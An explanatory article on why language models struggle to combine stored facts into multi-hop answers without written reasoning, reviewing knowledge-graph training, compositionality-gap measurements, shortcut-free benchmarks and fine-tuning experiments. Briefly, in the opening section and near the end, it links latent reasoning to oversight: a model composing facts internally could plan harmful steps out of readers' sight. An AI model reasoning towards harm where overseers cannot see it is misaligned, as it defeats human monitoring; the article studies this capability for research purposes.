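# Why language models that memorise facts still struggle with multi-hop questions, and what graph structure adds to training on single triples

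## Facts as triples and questions as paths

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that require more than one fact. For example, "Where was the director of *Violet Tendencies* born?" requires one fact linking the film to its director and another linking the director to a birthplace. Large language models learn an enormous number of facts from their training text and can usually recite them one at a time, but they have more trouble combining two. A model may name the film's director and, in a separate question, the director's birthplace, yet get the combined question wrong when it has to answer immediately.

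The failure makes it harder to keep a model up to date. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns who has become president but still cannot name the president's spouse, although it knows whom that person married. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) connects the same problem to safety. If models cannot combine even two facts without writing out the steps, they may also have to write out more complicated reasoning, including reasoning towards something harmful, where people can read it. One family of remedies treats facts as a network and puts the connections between them into the training text along with the facts.

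### A small graph

A triple records one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, (Violet Tendencies, director, Casper Andreas) means that Casper Andreas directed the 2010 romantic comedy *Violet Tendencies*. The survey *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes the usual way to turn triples into a knowledge graph. Each subject or object is an entity and becomes a node, and each triple becomes an arrow from subject to object, labelled with the relation. In the small graph below, the path from the film to Sweden is an example from *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models* (Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri, 2023), and the other rows add some surrounding facts.

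| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Violet Tendencies | director | Casper Andreas |
| Violet Tendencies | screenwriter | Jesse Archer |
| A Four Letter Word | director | Casper Andreas |
| Casper Andreas | place of birth | Sweden |
| Casper Andreas | year of birth | 1972 |
| Sweden | capital | Stockholm |

A hop is one step along an arrow. A chain of *k* hops is a sequence (v₀, r₁, v₁, …, rₖ, vₖ) in which each (vᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, vᵢ) is a triple in the graph. A *k*-hop question gives the starting entity v₀ and the relations, and asks for the last entity, vₖ. It does not name the entities in between, which are called bridge entities. In the question about the film's director, the bridge is Casper Andreas. Asking for the capital of the country where the director was born adds a third hop and makes Sweden a second bridge.

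Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, write the same thing as nested functions: birthplace(director(Violet Tendencies)) = Sweden. The notation works only if each relation has one object for a given subject. If a film had two directors, director(film) would have two values, so Detkov and colleagues restrict their questions to single-valued relations such as father, founder and birth year.

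### How a fact gets into the weights

The transformer, the type of network under most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and at the end gives a probability to every token that could come next. What the layers compute depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training compares the network's prediction with the token that actually follows, and charges a penalty, the loss:

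L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. After each batch of text, training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

Single-triple training applies this to one fact at a time. In the format of Misra and colleagues, the input is "Violet Tendencies ; director" and the target is "Casper Andreas". A separate example has the input "Casper Andreas ; place of birth" and the target "Sweden". Here, the weights hold a fact when the network produces the object from the subject and relation alone. This definition is based on behaviour because nobody can read a table of triples directly from a network. There is also some physical evidence that the weights hold facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews work that treats certain layers as memories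 matching keys to values, and that locates and edits individual facts inside them.

How well a model stores a fact also depends on the way the training text presents it. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) train models on five paraphrases of every invented biography, with the attributes in shuffled order, because earlier work had found this variety necessary for reliable recall.

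The two training examples about the film and its director don't penalise a wrong answer to the combined question. A network could reach zero loss on both and still output "Norway" when asked where the director of *Violet Tendencies* was born. Path training instead puts connected triples into one sequence, such as "Violet Tendencies ; director ; Casper Andreas ; place of birth ; Sweden". These sequences often come from random walks, which start at an entity and repeatedly follow an arrow chosen at random.

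Studies differ in which tokens they include in the training loss, and this affects how widely their results apply. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that many controlled experiments compute the loss only on the answer, whereas ordinary language models are trained on every token. Many of the other tokens are unpredictable. After "the mother of Anna's", the text might continue with a birthplace, an employer or anything else. Findings from answer-only training may therefore not hold for a model that has to predict the whole sentence.

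### Three conditions for the same question

| Condition | What the model receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the weights, latent answer | The question alone | "Sweden" |
| Facts in the weights, written reasoning | The question, with room to work it out | "The director is Casper Andreas, who was born in Sweden." |
| Facts in the prompt | Both facts as sentences, then the question | "Sweden" |

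A latent answer is one the model gives without writing any intermediate step. The model has to find Andreas and then use him to find Sweden inside its layers, before it produces the first token of the answer. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, every token the model writes becomes part of its own input. Once it has written "Casper Andreas", the subject of the next triple is in the text, and the remaining step is the kind of recall that single-triple training taught. Balesni and colleagues switch between the two by changing only the instruction, which asks for the answer either "step by step" or directly, with no other text around it.

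Latent answering is useful even when a model can write out its reasoning. Allen-Zhu (2025) notes in *Physics of Language Models* that a model able to take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deep in a text of the same length.

When the facts are in the prompt, a model does not need to recall them from its weights and only has to join them. Detkov and colleagues tested large models from three openly available families, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of real facts with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, among sixteen decoy chains, the models answered 100% of two-hop questions correctly. From memory they answered 37–64% correctly, even though the test included only chains for which the model had answered every single-fact question correctly.

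Supplying facts in the prompt removes the need to store them, but smaller models can still fail to combine them. Allen-Zhu gave networks of up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) three birth years and three statements of the type "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and the other networks stayed within five points of guessing. These were all base models, which have only been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

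### The compositionality gap and its baseline

A wrong answer to a two-hop question has two possible causes. The model may lack one of the facts, or it may hold both and fail to combine them. The compositionality gap isolates the failure to combine:

gap = 1 − (questions right on both hops and on the combination) ÷ (questions right on both hops)

If a model answers both single-hop parts correctly for 800 of 1,000 questions, but answers the combined question correctly for only 300 of those 800, its gap is 62.5%. The measure excludes the other 200 questions because they test whether the model knows the facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) use this measure in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* and credit the term to Ofir Press and colleagues, who documented the gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022. Detkov and colleagues filtered their chains for known facts, so their two-hop scores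 from memory, 37–64% correct, correspond directly to gaps of 36–63%.

The gap can make a model look better at combining facts than it is, because a right answer reached by a shortcut, meaning any method that skips the chain, still counts as a combination. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions leads from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to its maker and then to the maker's headquarters. The answer is the city of Toyota, so a model can get it right by copying the first word of the question. Words that often appear together can provide a less visible shortcut. A model that has often read a film's title near the word "Swedish" may answer "Sweden" without identifying the director. For this reason, Detkov and colleagues discard chains in which an entity's name appears inside an earlier entity's name, and chains in which two entities that are not adjacent in the chain are directly linked.

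Overall accuracy can also be compared with a baseline calculated from single-hop accuracy. If a model gets each hop right 97% of the time and errors on the two hops are independent, it has both facts for 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 94% of questions. A model that always combined the facts correctly would therefore score about 94%, or about 91% on three-hop questions. The two-hop figure changes little if the errors are not independent. Each hop fails on 3% of questions, so between 3% and 6% of questions are missing at least one fact, and the score should be between 94% and 97%.

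Karmim and colleagues' networks scored 97% on single facts but about 1% on two-hop questions. Missing facts can explain at most a few points of that gap.

### Why a model cannot store every path

A model could avoid joining facts by memorising the answer to every chain, but each extra hop multiplies the number of chains. A graph with N entities and d outgoing arrows from each has N × dᵏ chains of *k* hops. The graphs in *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) have 500 entities with 10 outgoing arrows each, which gives 5,000 triples, 50,000 two-hop chains and 500,000 three-hop chains.

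These numbers translate roughly into network size. Picking one entity out of 500 takes about 9 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a plain list of answers would fill about 2.5 parameters per answer.

| Hops | Chains | Parameters filled by a list of answers |
|---|---|---|
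| 1 | 5,000 | about 12,500 |
| 2 | 50,000 | about 125,000 |
| 3 | 500,000 | about 1.25 million |
| 5 | 50 million | about 125 million |

A small experimental network of a few million parameters could hold the two-hop list, so memorisation is a possible explanation for results on toy graphs. At five hops, the list for a world of only 500 entities would fill a network the size of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Real graphs are far larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that storing just the single facts of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Each further hop would multiply the storage needed by the number of arrows per entity, which is infeasible, and no training text would list all the chains.

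Chaining requires a network to store far fewer facts than memorising the joint answers. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares how many each solution has to store. A memorising network keeps the triples and the joint answers, which total 55,000 items for all two-hop chains in the 500-entity graph. A chaining network keeps the triples and, in the paper's analysis, at most one further copy of them, so no more than 10,000 items. This comparison doesn't show whether training finds the smaller solution.

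### Exposed and unexposed facts

A high score on new two-hop questions does not yet show that a model has learned a general way to combine facts. Suppose the training data include two worked two-hop questions about films with the same director. One goes from *Violet Tendencies* through the director to Sweden, and the other goes from *A Four Letter Word* through the director to 1972, the director's birth year. A test then asks for the birth year of the director of *Violet Tendencies*. The question is new, but each of its triples already appeared in one of the training questions. Such triples are exposed facts, and papers call questions built on them in-distribution.

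A network could answer a two-hop question using a second hop that works only for bridge entities seen in training, such as Andreas. Zhang and Chen group this with memorised answers because both depend on what the two-hop examples contained.

Only questions built on unexposed facts test a general ability to chain. The network sees these facts in training as single triples, never as part of a chain, and papers call the questions out-of-distribution. No training example gives the answer to the combined question or uses the bridge entity to link the two facts, so the network cannot rely on a memorised chain. It has to recall one fact, take its object and recall the next fact about that object, by a procedure that works for any entity whose facts it holds.

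Experiments differ in how strictly they separate the triples used in multi-hop training examples from those used in tests. Wang and colleagues keep 5% of the triples in a single graph out of all training chains, but an entity in one of those triples may still be a bridge in training chains made from other triples. Fu and colleagues use two graphs that share relations but no entities. They train on every triple in both, but take all their two-hop training examples from one graph and use the other for the harder test. Karmim and colleagues use a split much like this with invented people, whose friends and enemies all belong to their own group.

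Exposure can also differ between the two hops of a question. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore test all four combinations of exposed and unexposed first and second hops, and find that exposure of the second hop determines the outcome.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which facts appeared together in a released model's training text, because that text is often secret and in any case too large to search for every relevant pairing. A single film review that mentions "the Swedish director of *Violet Tendencies*" could let a model give the director's nationality without combining two separate facts. Balesni and colleagues therefore use invented facts, such as a man named Russ whose wife, Hay, was born in a city called Showing, so that correct answers cannot come from earlier training. They also warn that an artificial set-up, far from the way leading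 models learn, may produce failures of its own.

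## Tests of released models on facts they already know

Ofir Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap in 2022 and measured it with a test set called Compositional Celebrities. Each of its 8,693 questions starts from a famous person. One type asks for the calling code of the country where the person was born, and another for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the person's birth year. The GPT-3 models regularly got such questions wrong even when they answered both parts correctly.

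Later models have the gap too. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement in 2025 on 18 tasks, some about facts (a book's author, then the author's birth year) and some about words or numbers (add 100, then double the result). Each model saw ten examples, each with only an input and an answer, and then a new input. The gap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. On a smaller test of four tasks, the average gap fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Most of this drop occurred among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned version of the largest one. Two of the four tasks are not about facts in a knowledge graph, so these averages are only a rough guide to how well the models chain triples.

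### How shortcuts inflate the score

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model should get from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often read her name near "United States" could give that answer without recalling any year. It could also ignore her and still answer correctly, because "United States" is a good guess for many sentences that end in "the country of". This second shortcut is harder to notice because it doesn't depend on training text that links the person to the answer.

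To check the older test, Compositional Celebrities, for possible shortcuts, Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for documents containing each question's celebrity and answer together. They found at least one such document for 85% of the questions. The share was 100% for questions about a capital city, but only 21% for those asking for a country's name in Urdu. A shared document makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that a model learned the pairing or used it, so the share of right answers that came from shortcuts is unknown.

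The same team built two test sets with nearly the same mix of question types, one with precautions against shortcuts and one without, and ran the same models on both. Scores were about three times as high on the set without precautions. Some of that difference may be due to fame, because a person mentioned in the same documents as many possible answers is also likely to appear often in the model's training data. Even so, a test without these precautions can make a model look much better at combining facts than it is.

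### Removing the shortcuts

To build SOCRATES, the protected set, Yang and colleagues began with pairs of connected triples from Wikidata. They chose relations whose single facts are well known but whose combination is rare in ordinary writing. They rejected pairs in which the starting entity gives away the bridge, such as the University of Washington and the United States. They also left out questions like the Johansson one, where a different, popular relation leads straight to the answer. They then used templates to turn the remaining pairs into about 100,000 unfinished sentences, which any language model can continue.

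The filter that removed the most questions searched 4.8 billion documents in six public collections of training text. It dropped a question if any name for the starting entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. Only 7,232 questions remained.

A document search cannot detect a model that guesses from the wording alone, so each model also gets the question with the person removed ("in the year the person was born"). If it still gives the right answer, the question does not count for that model. Replies also do not count if they list several candidates or mention the bridge before the answer, as in "1984, United States". The score on what remains equals one minus the compositionality gap.

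The best of the 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, did very well on one kind of question and very badly on another.

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and a typical year question asks who won the literature Nobel in the year a person was born. The overall score of 8% is close to the score for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. A set with more country questions would have given a much higher figure, so the 8% does not show how often these models combined facts in general.

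It isn't clear why countries are so much easier. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about a country together, or already combined. The first step may also need little recall. The name of a Philippine university, for example, may be so closely tied to the Philippines that a model identifies the country almost as soon as it reads the name. A birth year, however, is one of many numbers associated with a person, and the model has to look it up.

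### Chains that run through numbers

Researchers can prevent shortcuts without searching billions of documents by asking questions that nobody would write down. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) links unrelated facts through whole numbers. A question might start with the age at which the poet Alexander Pushkin died (37), move to the 37th state to join the United States (Nebraska), and end with that state's flower (goldenrod). Pushkin and goldenrod have no obvious reason to appear in the same document.

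Every question starts with a fact whose value is a number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element, a state by order of admission, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. The question can continue to the state's motto or the winner's birthday, and some of these facts give a new number, which allows a fourth hop. Greenblatt chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The templates exclude phrases such as "17th US president" because they appear so often with the person's name, here Andrew Johnson, that a model can recognise him without a separate step.

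The models had to answer immediately. An answer counted as wrong if any words came before it, apart from a few fixed phrases such as "the answer is". GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Two newer models did better, especially when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
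|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler contains no information about the question, and the model cannot use it to write down an intermediate result because it is part of the prompt. It does allow more computation, since a transformer runs its layers at every token and later tokens can use the results from earlier ones. Repeating the question several times helped by a similar amount. These scores therefore still measure latent answering, but they also show that which questions a model can answer this way depends on how much text comes between the question and the answer.

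On four-hop questions, every model that Greenblatt tested was at or near the level of guessing.

Unlike SOCRATES, this test did not remove questions for which a model lacked one of the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so missing facts cannot explain much of its difficulty with multi-hop questions, but GPT-4 may well have lacked some of them. Gemini has no setting that turns its written reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt still put the chance that hidden reasoning had raised Gemini's scores significantly at a bit under 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions count against this, because a model that was writing out hidden steps should have answered those correctly too.

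Two-hop accuracy also depends on how well known the facts are. With more prominent facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Any claim that a model can answer two-hop questions therefore depends partly on the facts in the test.

### Two facts at once, or one after the other

Some models can recall two facts in one go, so difficulty doing that probably doesn't explain why they struggle with multi-hop questions. Greenblatt tested this with sums. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao had proposed testing future models by asking for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Neither fact depends on the other, so a network can look up both at the same time and add them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On a set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini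 3 Pro 89.0%.

In a harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. This adds only one recall, but that recall can't begin until the model has the sum. Opus 4.5 dropped to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. Opus 4.5 almost never failed a single hop, so naming an element from its number was not the problem. These models recall several facts side by side fairly well, and most of the difficulty comes from having to use the result of one step to start the next.

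### The same chains from memory and from the prompt

A model that fails to chain recalled facts might be unable to chain any facts, or only those stored in its weights. Detkov and colleagues separated these possibilities in October 2026 by testing the same kinds of chains with the facts in different places. They took chains of one to six hops from Wikidata, using 30 relations and 200 chains for each length. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, and the memory test used only facts they knew.

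At two hops, the models scored 37–64% from memory and 100% with the facts in the prompt. The gap widened on longer chains, then narrowed. From memory, accuracy was at most 12% at four hops and beyond. With the facts in the prompt, it stayed at 94% or higher up to three hops, then fell. Kimi, which held up best, scored 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek did no better than guessing by five hops, and Nemotron by six.

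Even with every fact in its prompt, a model can therefore follow a chain for only a few steps without writing out the intermediate steps. The limit is much lower when the model has to recall the facts from its weights.

The models scored highest on long chains when the prompt stated the facts under their real names, which let them use both the prompt and memory. At six hops they answered 36–71% correctly, compared with 4–29% when invented names prevented them from using memory and 2–6% from memory alone. The two sources apparently support each other. A model may recognise part of a chain from memory and need the prompt only for the rest, though the test doesn't show how the models combined the two.

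The 100% score for facts in the prompt also depends on the task. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The connections have no labels to show which one to follow, and the model must also check the point against all the direct neighbours to rule out a shorter route. A Wikidata chain is easier because each relation in the question identifies a single connection to follow.

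Allen-Zhu's base models had trouble even with short birth-year chains in the prompt. The largest transformers were trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, yet adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their small advantage over guessing. Every model scored at least 99% when the same prompts needed just one hop and contained no extra text. In these training runs, latent two-hop answering appears long after single facts have become easy, and it is fragile. The models that score 100% in the test by Detkov and colleagues come from the leading open families and have had much more training than Allen-Zhu's.

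The scores from memory in that test are probably too high, because Detkov and colleagues checked their chains for direct links in Wikidata but did not search any training text. One example asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. A short biography of Steven Spielberg will mention both 1946 and *Jaws*, so SOCRATES would have excluded the question. This may partly explain why open models of 2026 score 37–64% here, when the best models of 2024 scored about 6% on questions with a year as the bridge. The models have also improved, and the two tests use different relations, so the scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

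### GPT-6 Astra passes four hops

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeded the four-hop limit that Greenblatt had found. One tester wrote 24 new prompts and gave them to Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, telling both to give the final answer immediately. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. The tester estimated that Astra could handle four to five hops, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure, and that Sol could handle two to three.

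One group of prompts shows how accuracy changes as the chain grows. Every prompt ends with the same three steps, in which the model finds the inventor a capital's airport is named after, counts the letters in the inventor's surname, and names the element with that atomic number. The shortest prompt names the capital, Belgrade. Longer prompts ask for the last capital down the Danube instead, and some also make the model identify the river.

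| The question starts from | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, born in Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The number of steps depends on whether one includes counting letters, which is a different sort of operation from recalling a fact. The answers are also easier to guess than in Greenblatt's test. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guesses using only the end of the question has perhaps one chance in seven of being right. Astra's 20% on the longest version is close to that, but its 70% and 62% are far above it.

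The test is small, with 540 answers to only 24 prompts. Asking a question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not how well it would answer others. Astra was not tested on Greenblatt's four-hop questions here, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier scores. They do show that a released model can get past three hops without writing out any steps. Testers describe Astra as a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once, and this may have contributed to the improvement.

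A larger test gives a similar result, but what it measures is less clear. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), where "no-CoT" means answering without a chain of thought, includes 1,000 "n-hop lookup" questions with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, got 63% right and Astra got 100%. The post lists the task under abstract reasoning and does not explain its format, but the word "lookup" suggests that the prompt supplies a table of facts. If so, the ten-hop result applies to facts in the prompt, and the figure for facts Astra recalls from memory remains about four to five hops.

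When Greenblatt put complete tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31% of the two-hop questions and 7% of the three-hop ones.

### With the reasoning written out

The same questions become much easier when a model can write down the steps. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. The type of bridge then mattered little, although it had made a large difference to latent answers. Yang and colleagues think the main reason for the improvement is that the model produces the bridge as text. Consistent with this, they found almost no questions that a model answered correctly without written reasoning but got wrong with it. Scores also rose far more with model size and the number of known facts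 when models wrote out their reasoning.

In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% overall with written reasoning, and more than 95% at each number of hops, including four. If it knows 99.7% of single facts and its errors are independent, it should know all four facts for 0.997⁴ ≈ 98.8% of the four-hop questions. Its four-hop score with written reasoning is therefore within about four points of what it would get if it never failed to combine the facts it knows. Greenblatt reviewed the remaining errors and judged them to be real mistakes by the model, which suggests that faulty questions did not lower the score.

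Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller improvement. They compared models trained to reason in writing with ordinary models of the same generation, and allowed 2,000 tokens for the reasoning. The gap fell from 49% for GPT-4o to 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for DeepSeek-R1. Their scoring may account for some of the remaining gap. In one of the four tasks, the correct answer is the Spanish translation of a word's opposite. Many words have several acceptable opposites, but only an exact match with the listed answer counts, so a correct translation of another acceptable opposite can be marked wrong.

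The other recent tests don't include this comparison. Detkov and colleagues ran all of their tests with reasoning off, and the 24 prompts for Astra tested only immediate answers.

### What unknown training data can hide

Most companies keep their training text secret, so SOCRATES uses public documents instead. Yang and colleagues tested this substitute by repeating their check with Google Search. Scores on some types of question stayed high even when Google found nowhere on the web where the start and the answer appeared together. Stored pairings are therefore an unlikely explanation for those scores, though still a possible one, because companies also train on text that is not on the web.

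Synthetic text is a particular concern because a company could generate training examples from a knowledge graph, including two-hop questions with their answers, and nobody outside would see them. Yang and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024, since a model trained that way should have scored higher than 8%. That argument doesn't apply to a model that does well, as Astra does, and practice on similar chains could be part of the reason for its score. The tester wrote new questions so that Astra could not have memorised those exact answers, but it may still have practised the same relations in sequence.

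OLMo 7B is the one model whose whole training text is open, and it comes with the data in order and copies of the network saved during training. Yang and colleagues went through 557 of those copies and found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some stage and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of these it had learned the single facts first. One was about the national anthem of the country where a certain Philippine university is located. The names of the university and the anthem never appeared in the same training sequence, so the model could not have stored the pair. Thirteen out of 110 is a low rate, but these answers are the best evidence from a finished model that ordinary training can lead a model to actually combine facts.

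Even this doesn't show that the model had learned a general way to chain facts. OLMo had surely read many other texts that go from something in the Philippines to another fact about the Philippines, which would make the second fact exposed. SOCRATES removes questions whose start and answer appear together, and Greenblatt's chains make it unlikely that they do, but neither test shows whether the facts in the middle were part of other chains.

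## Experiments that teach a finished model new facts

Researchers teach a finished model invented facts through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. Because the facts are invented, the model can't have learned to pair them earlier. If it then answers a question that combines two of them correctly, without writing out the intermediate step, that is good evidence that it chained the two facts, provided the fine-tuning text keeps them apart.

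### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of the same form, in which one person is married to another, who was born in a city. Every name is a single token, so some are ordinary words, such as Hay for a wife and Showing for her birthplace.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once immediately and once with written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the data contained only the two single facts, and the models were tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, there were 68,580 training examples.

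The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at the level of guessing.

A model can score zero and still have partial knowledge, for example if it ranks the right city second every time. The team therefore compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city picked at random from the other test answers. For Llama and Qwen, the only two models where this could be measured, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models had apparently learned nothing about which city went with which person. Latent answers also stayed at chance when the team removed the two-hop examples from the training data, although written reasoning then got worse.

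### Both facts in one document or prompt

Once each training document stated the marriage and then the birthplace, Llama 3 8B answered some of the test questions correctly without written reasoning. It also got some right with no fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with facts about ten other couples.

Success when both facts share a document is weak evidence of chaining because, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, the model can learn to expect the city name Showing after the name Russ. They also tried separating the two facts within the document. Adding a few sentences about the couple's height and love of climbing made little difference, but adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy. With ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss stayed better than random. Even with three other couples, a model that had learned only which cities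 shared a document with Russ would have just four to choose from, so that result doesn't settle whether the model chains the facts.

### Two repairs that failed

A transformer runs through its layers once, in order. To work out that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, it needs to retrieve the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into layers in that order, but the model did not get better at answering without writing out the intermediate step.

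They also added a loss term that penalised the model unless its internal state represented Hay while it processed a question about Russ. In one version, that state had to be one that would make the model output "Hay". In the other, it had to be similar to the list of numbers that represents "Hay" as an input. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The models had memorised the bridge for each training question without learning how to find the bridge for a new one.

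### One invented fact and one natural fact

The first version of the paper, published in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, concluded that models completely fail to combine facts they learned separately. It also reported that nine released models got no latent answers right in more than half the categories of real-world questions. It compared the failure to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer a question that starts from B, and suggested that both might be fundamental limits. A notice later added to that version warned that new evidence called for a more nuanced interpretation.

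The revised version adds an experiment, based on a design by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, in which only the first of the two facts is invented. For example, a model learns that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it may already know from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The team made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, and asked it 63 types of two-hop question.

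The models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. They correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined two facts without writing out intermediate steps. Since no training text linked Nadia to Odersky, the models must have combined two separately learned facts.

The ability is unreliable. If nearly all the right answers came from questions whose natural fact the model knew, it combined about 0.20 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 31% of the fact pairs it knew, a compositionality gap of roughly 70%. Accuracy also varied widely with the type of bridge and answer. Still, 20% accuracy rules out a complete inability, and the revised paper no longer has "curse" in its title or treats the failure on invented facts as a sign of a general limit. The scores for newer models on natural facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* also count against such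 a limit.

The revision also weakens the argument that models would have to write out harmful plans. It points out that the relevant facts may be in the prompt, where a model doesn't need to recall them.

### Why a natural fact might help

Balesni and colleagues found this result surprising and did not settle on an explanation, though preliminary tests ruled out differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and use of paraphrases.

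They hypothesise that the original failure occurs because the bridge has two roles. Hay is an output when the model learns whom Russ married, and an input when it learns where Hay was born. Training on the two facts separately doesn't force the internal form of the output to match the form the second step needs. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back.

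This hypothesis doesn't immediately explain the success with Scala, which is also an output in the fine-tuning data. It may be that the model has seen Scala in many texts and in both roles, whereas Hay appears in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their invented bridges may have appeared in too few facts for training to favour chaining. Wang and colleagues had found that this kind of ratio matters in small networks.

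*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how the amount of two-hop data a transformer can learn grows with its size. The results support the idea that a network must learn each fact twice to answer latently, but only once to answer with written reasoning. A natural fact about Scala could have gained its second copy during pretraining, if other texts used it as the second step of a chain. The birthplace of Hay could not have, because it was invented. This storage explanation would fit the finding by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that exposure of the second hop determines the outcome, but the experiment with Nadia doesn't test it directly.

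Fine-tuning may also store facts differently from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the reversal curse affects facts learned either way. The Scala result shows that a fine-tuned fact can at least serve as the first hop.

### Editing a fact the model already holds

Knowledge editing changes what a model has stored about one subject and relation, without retraining it from scratch. It provides a second test of chaining, because answers that depend on the edited fact should change too. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse.

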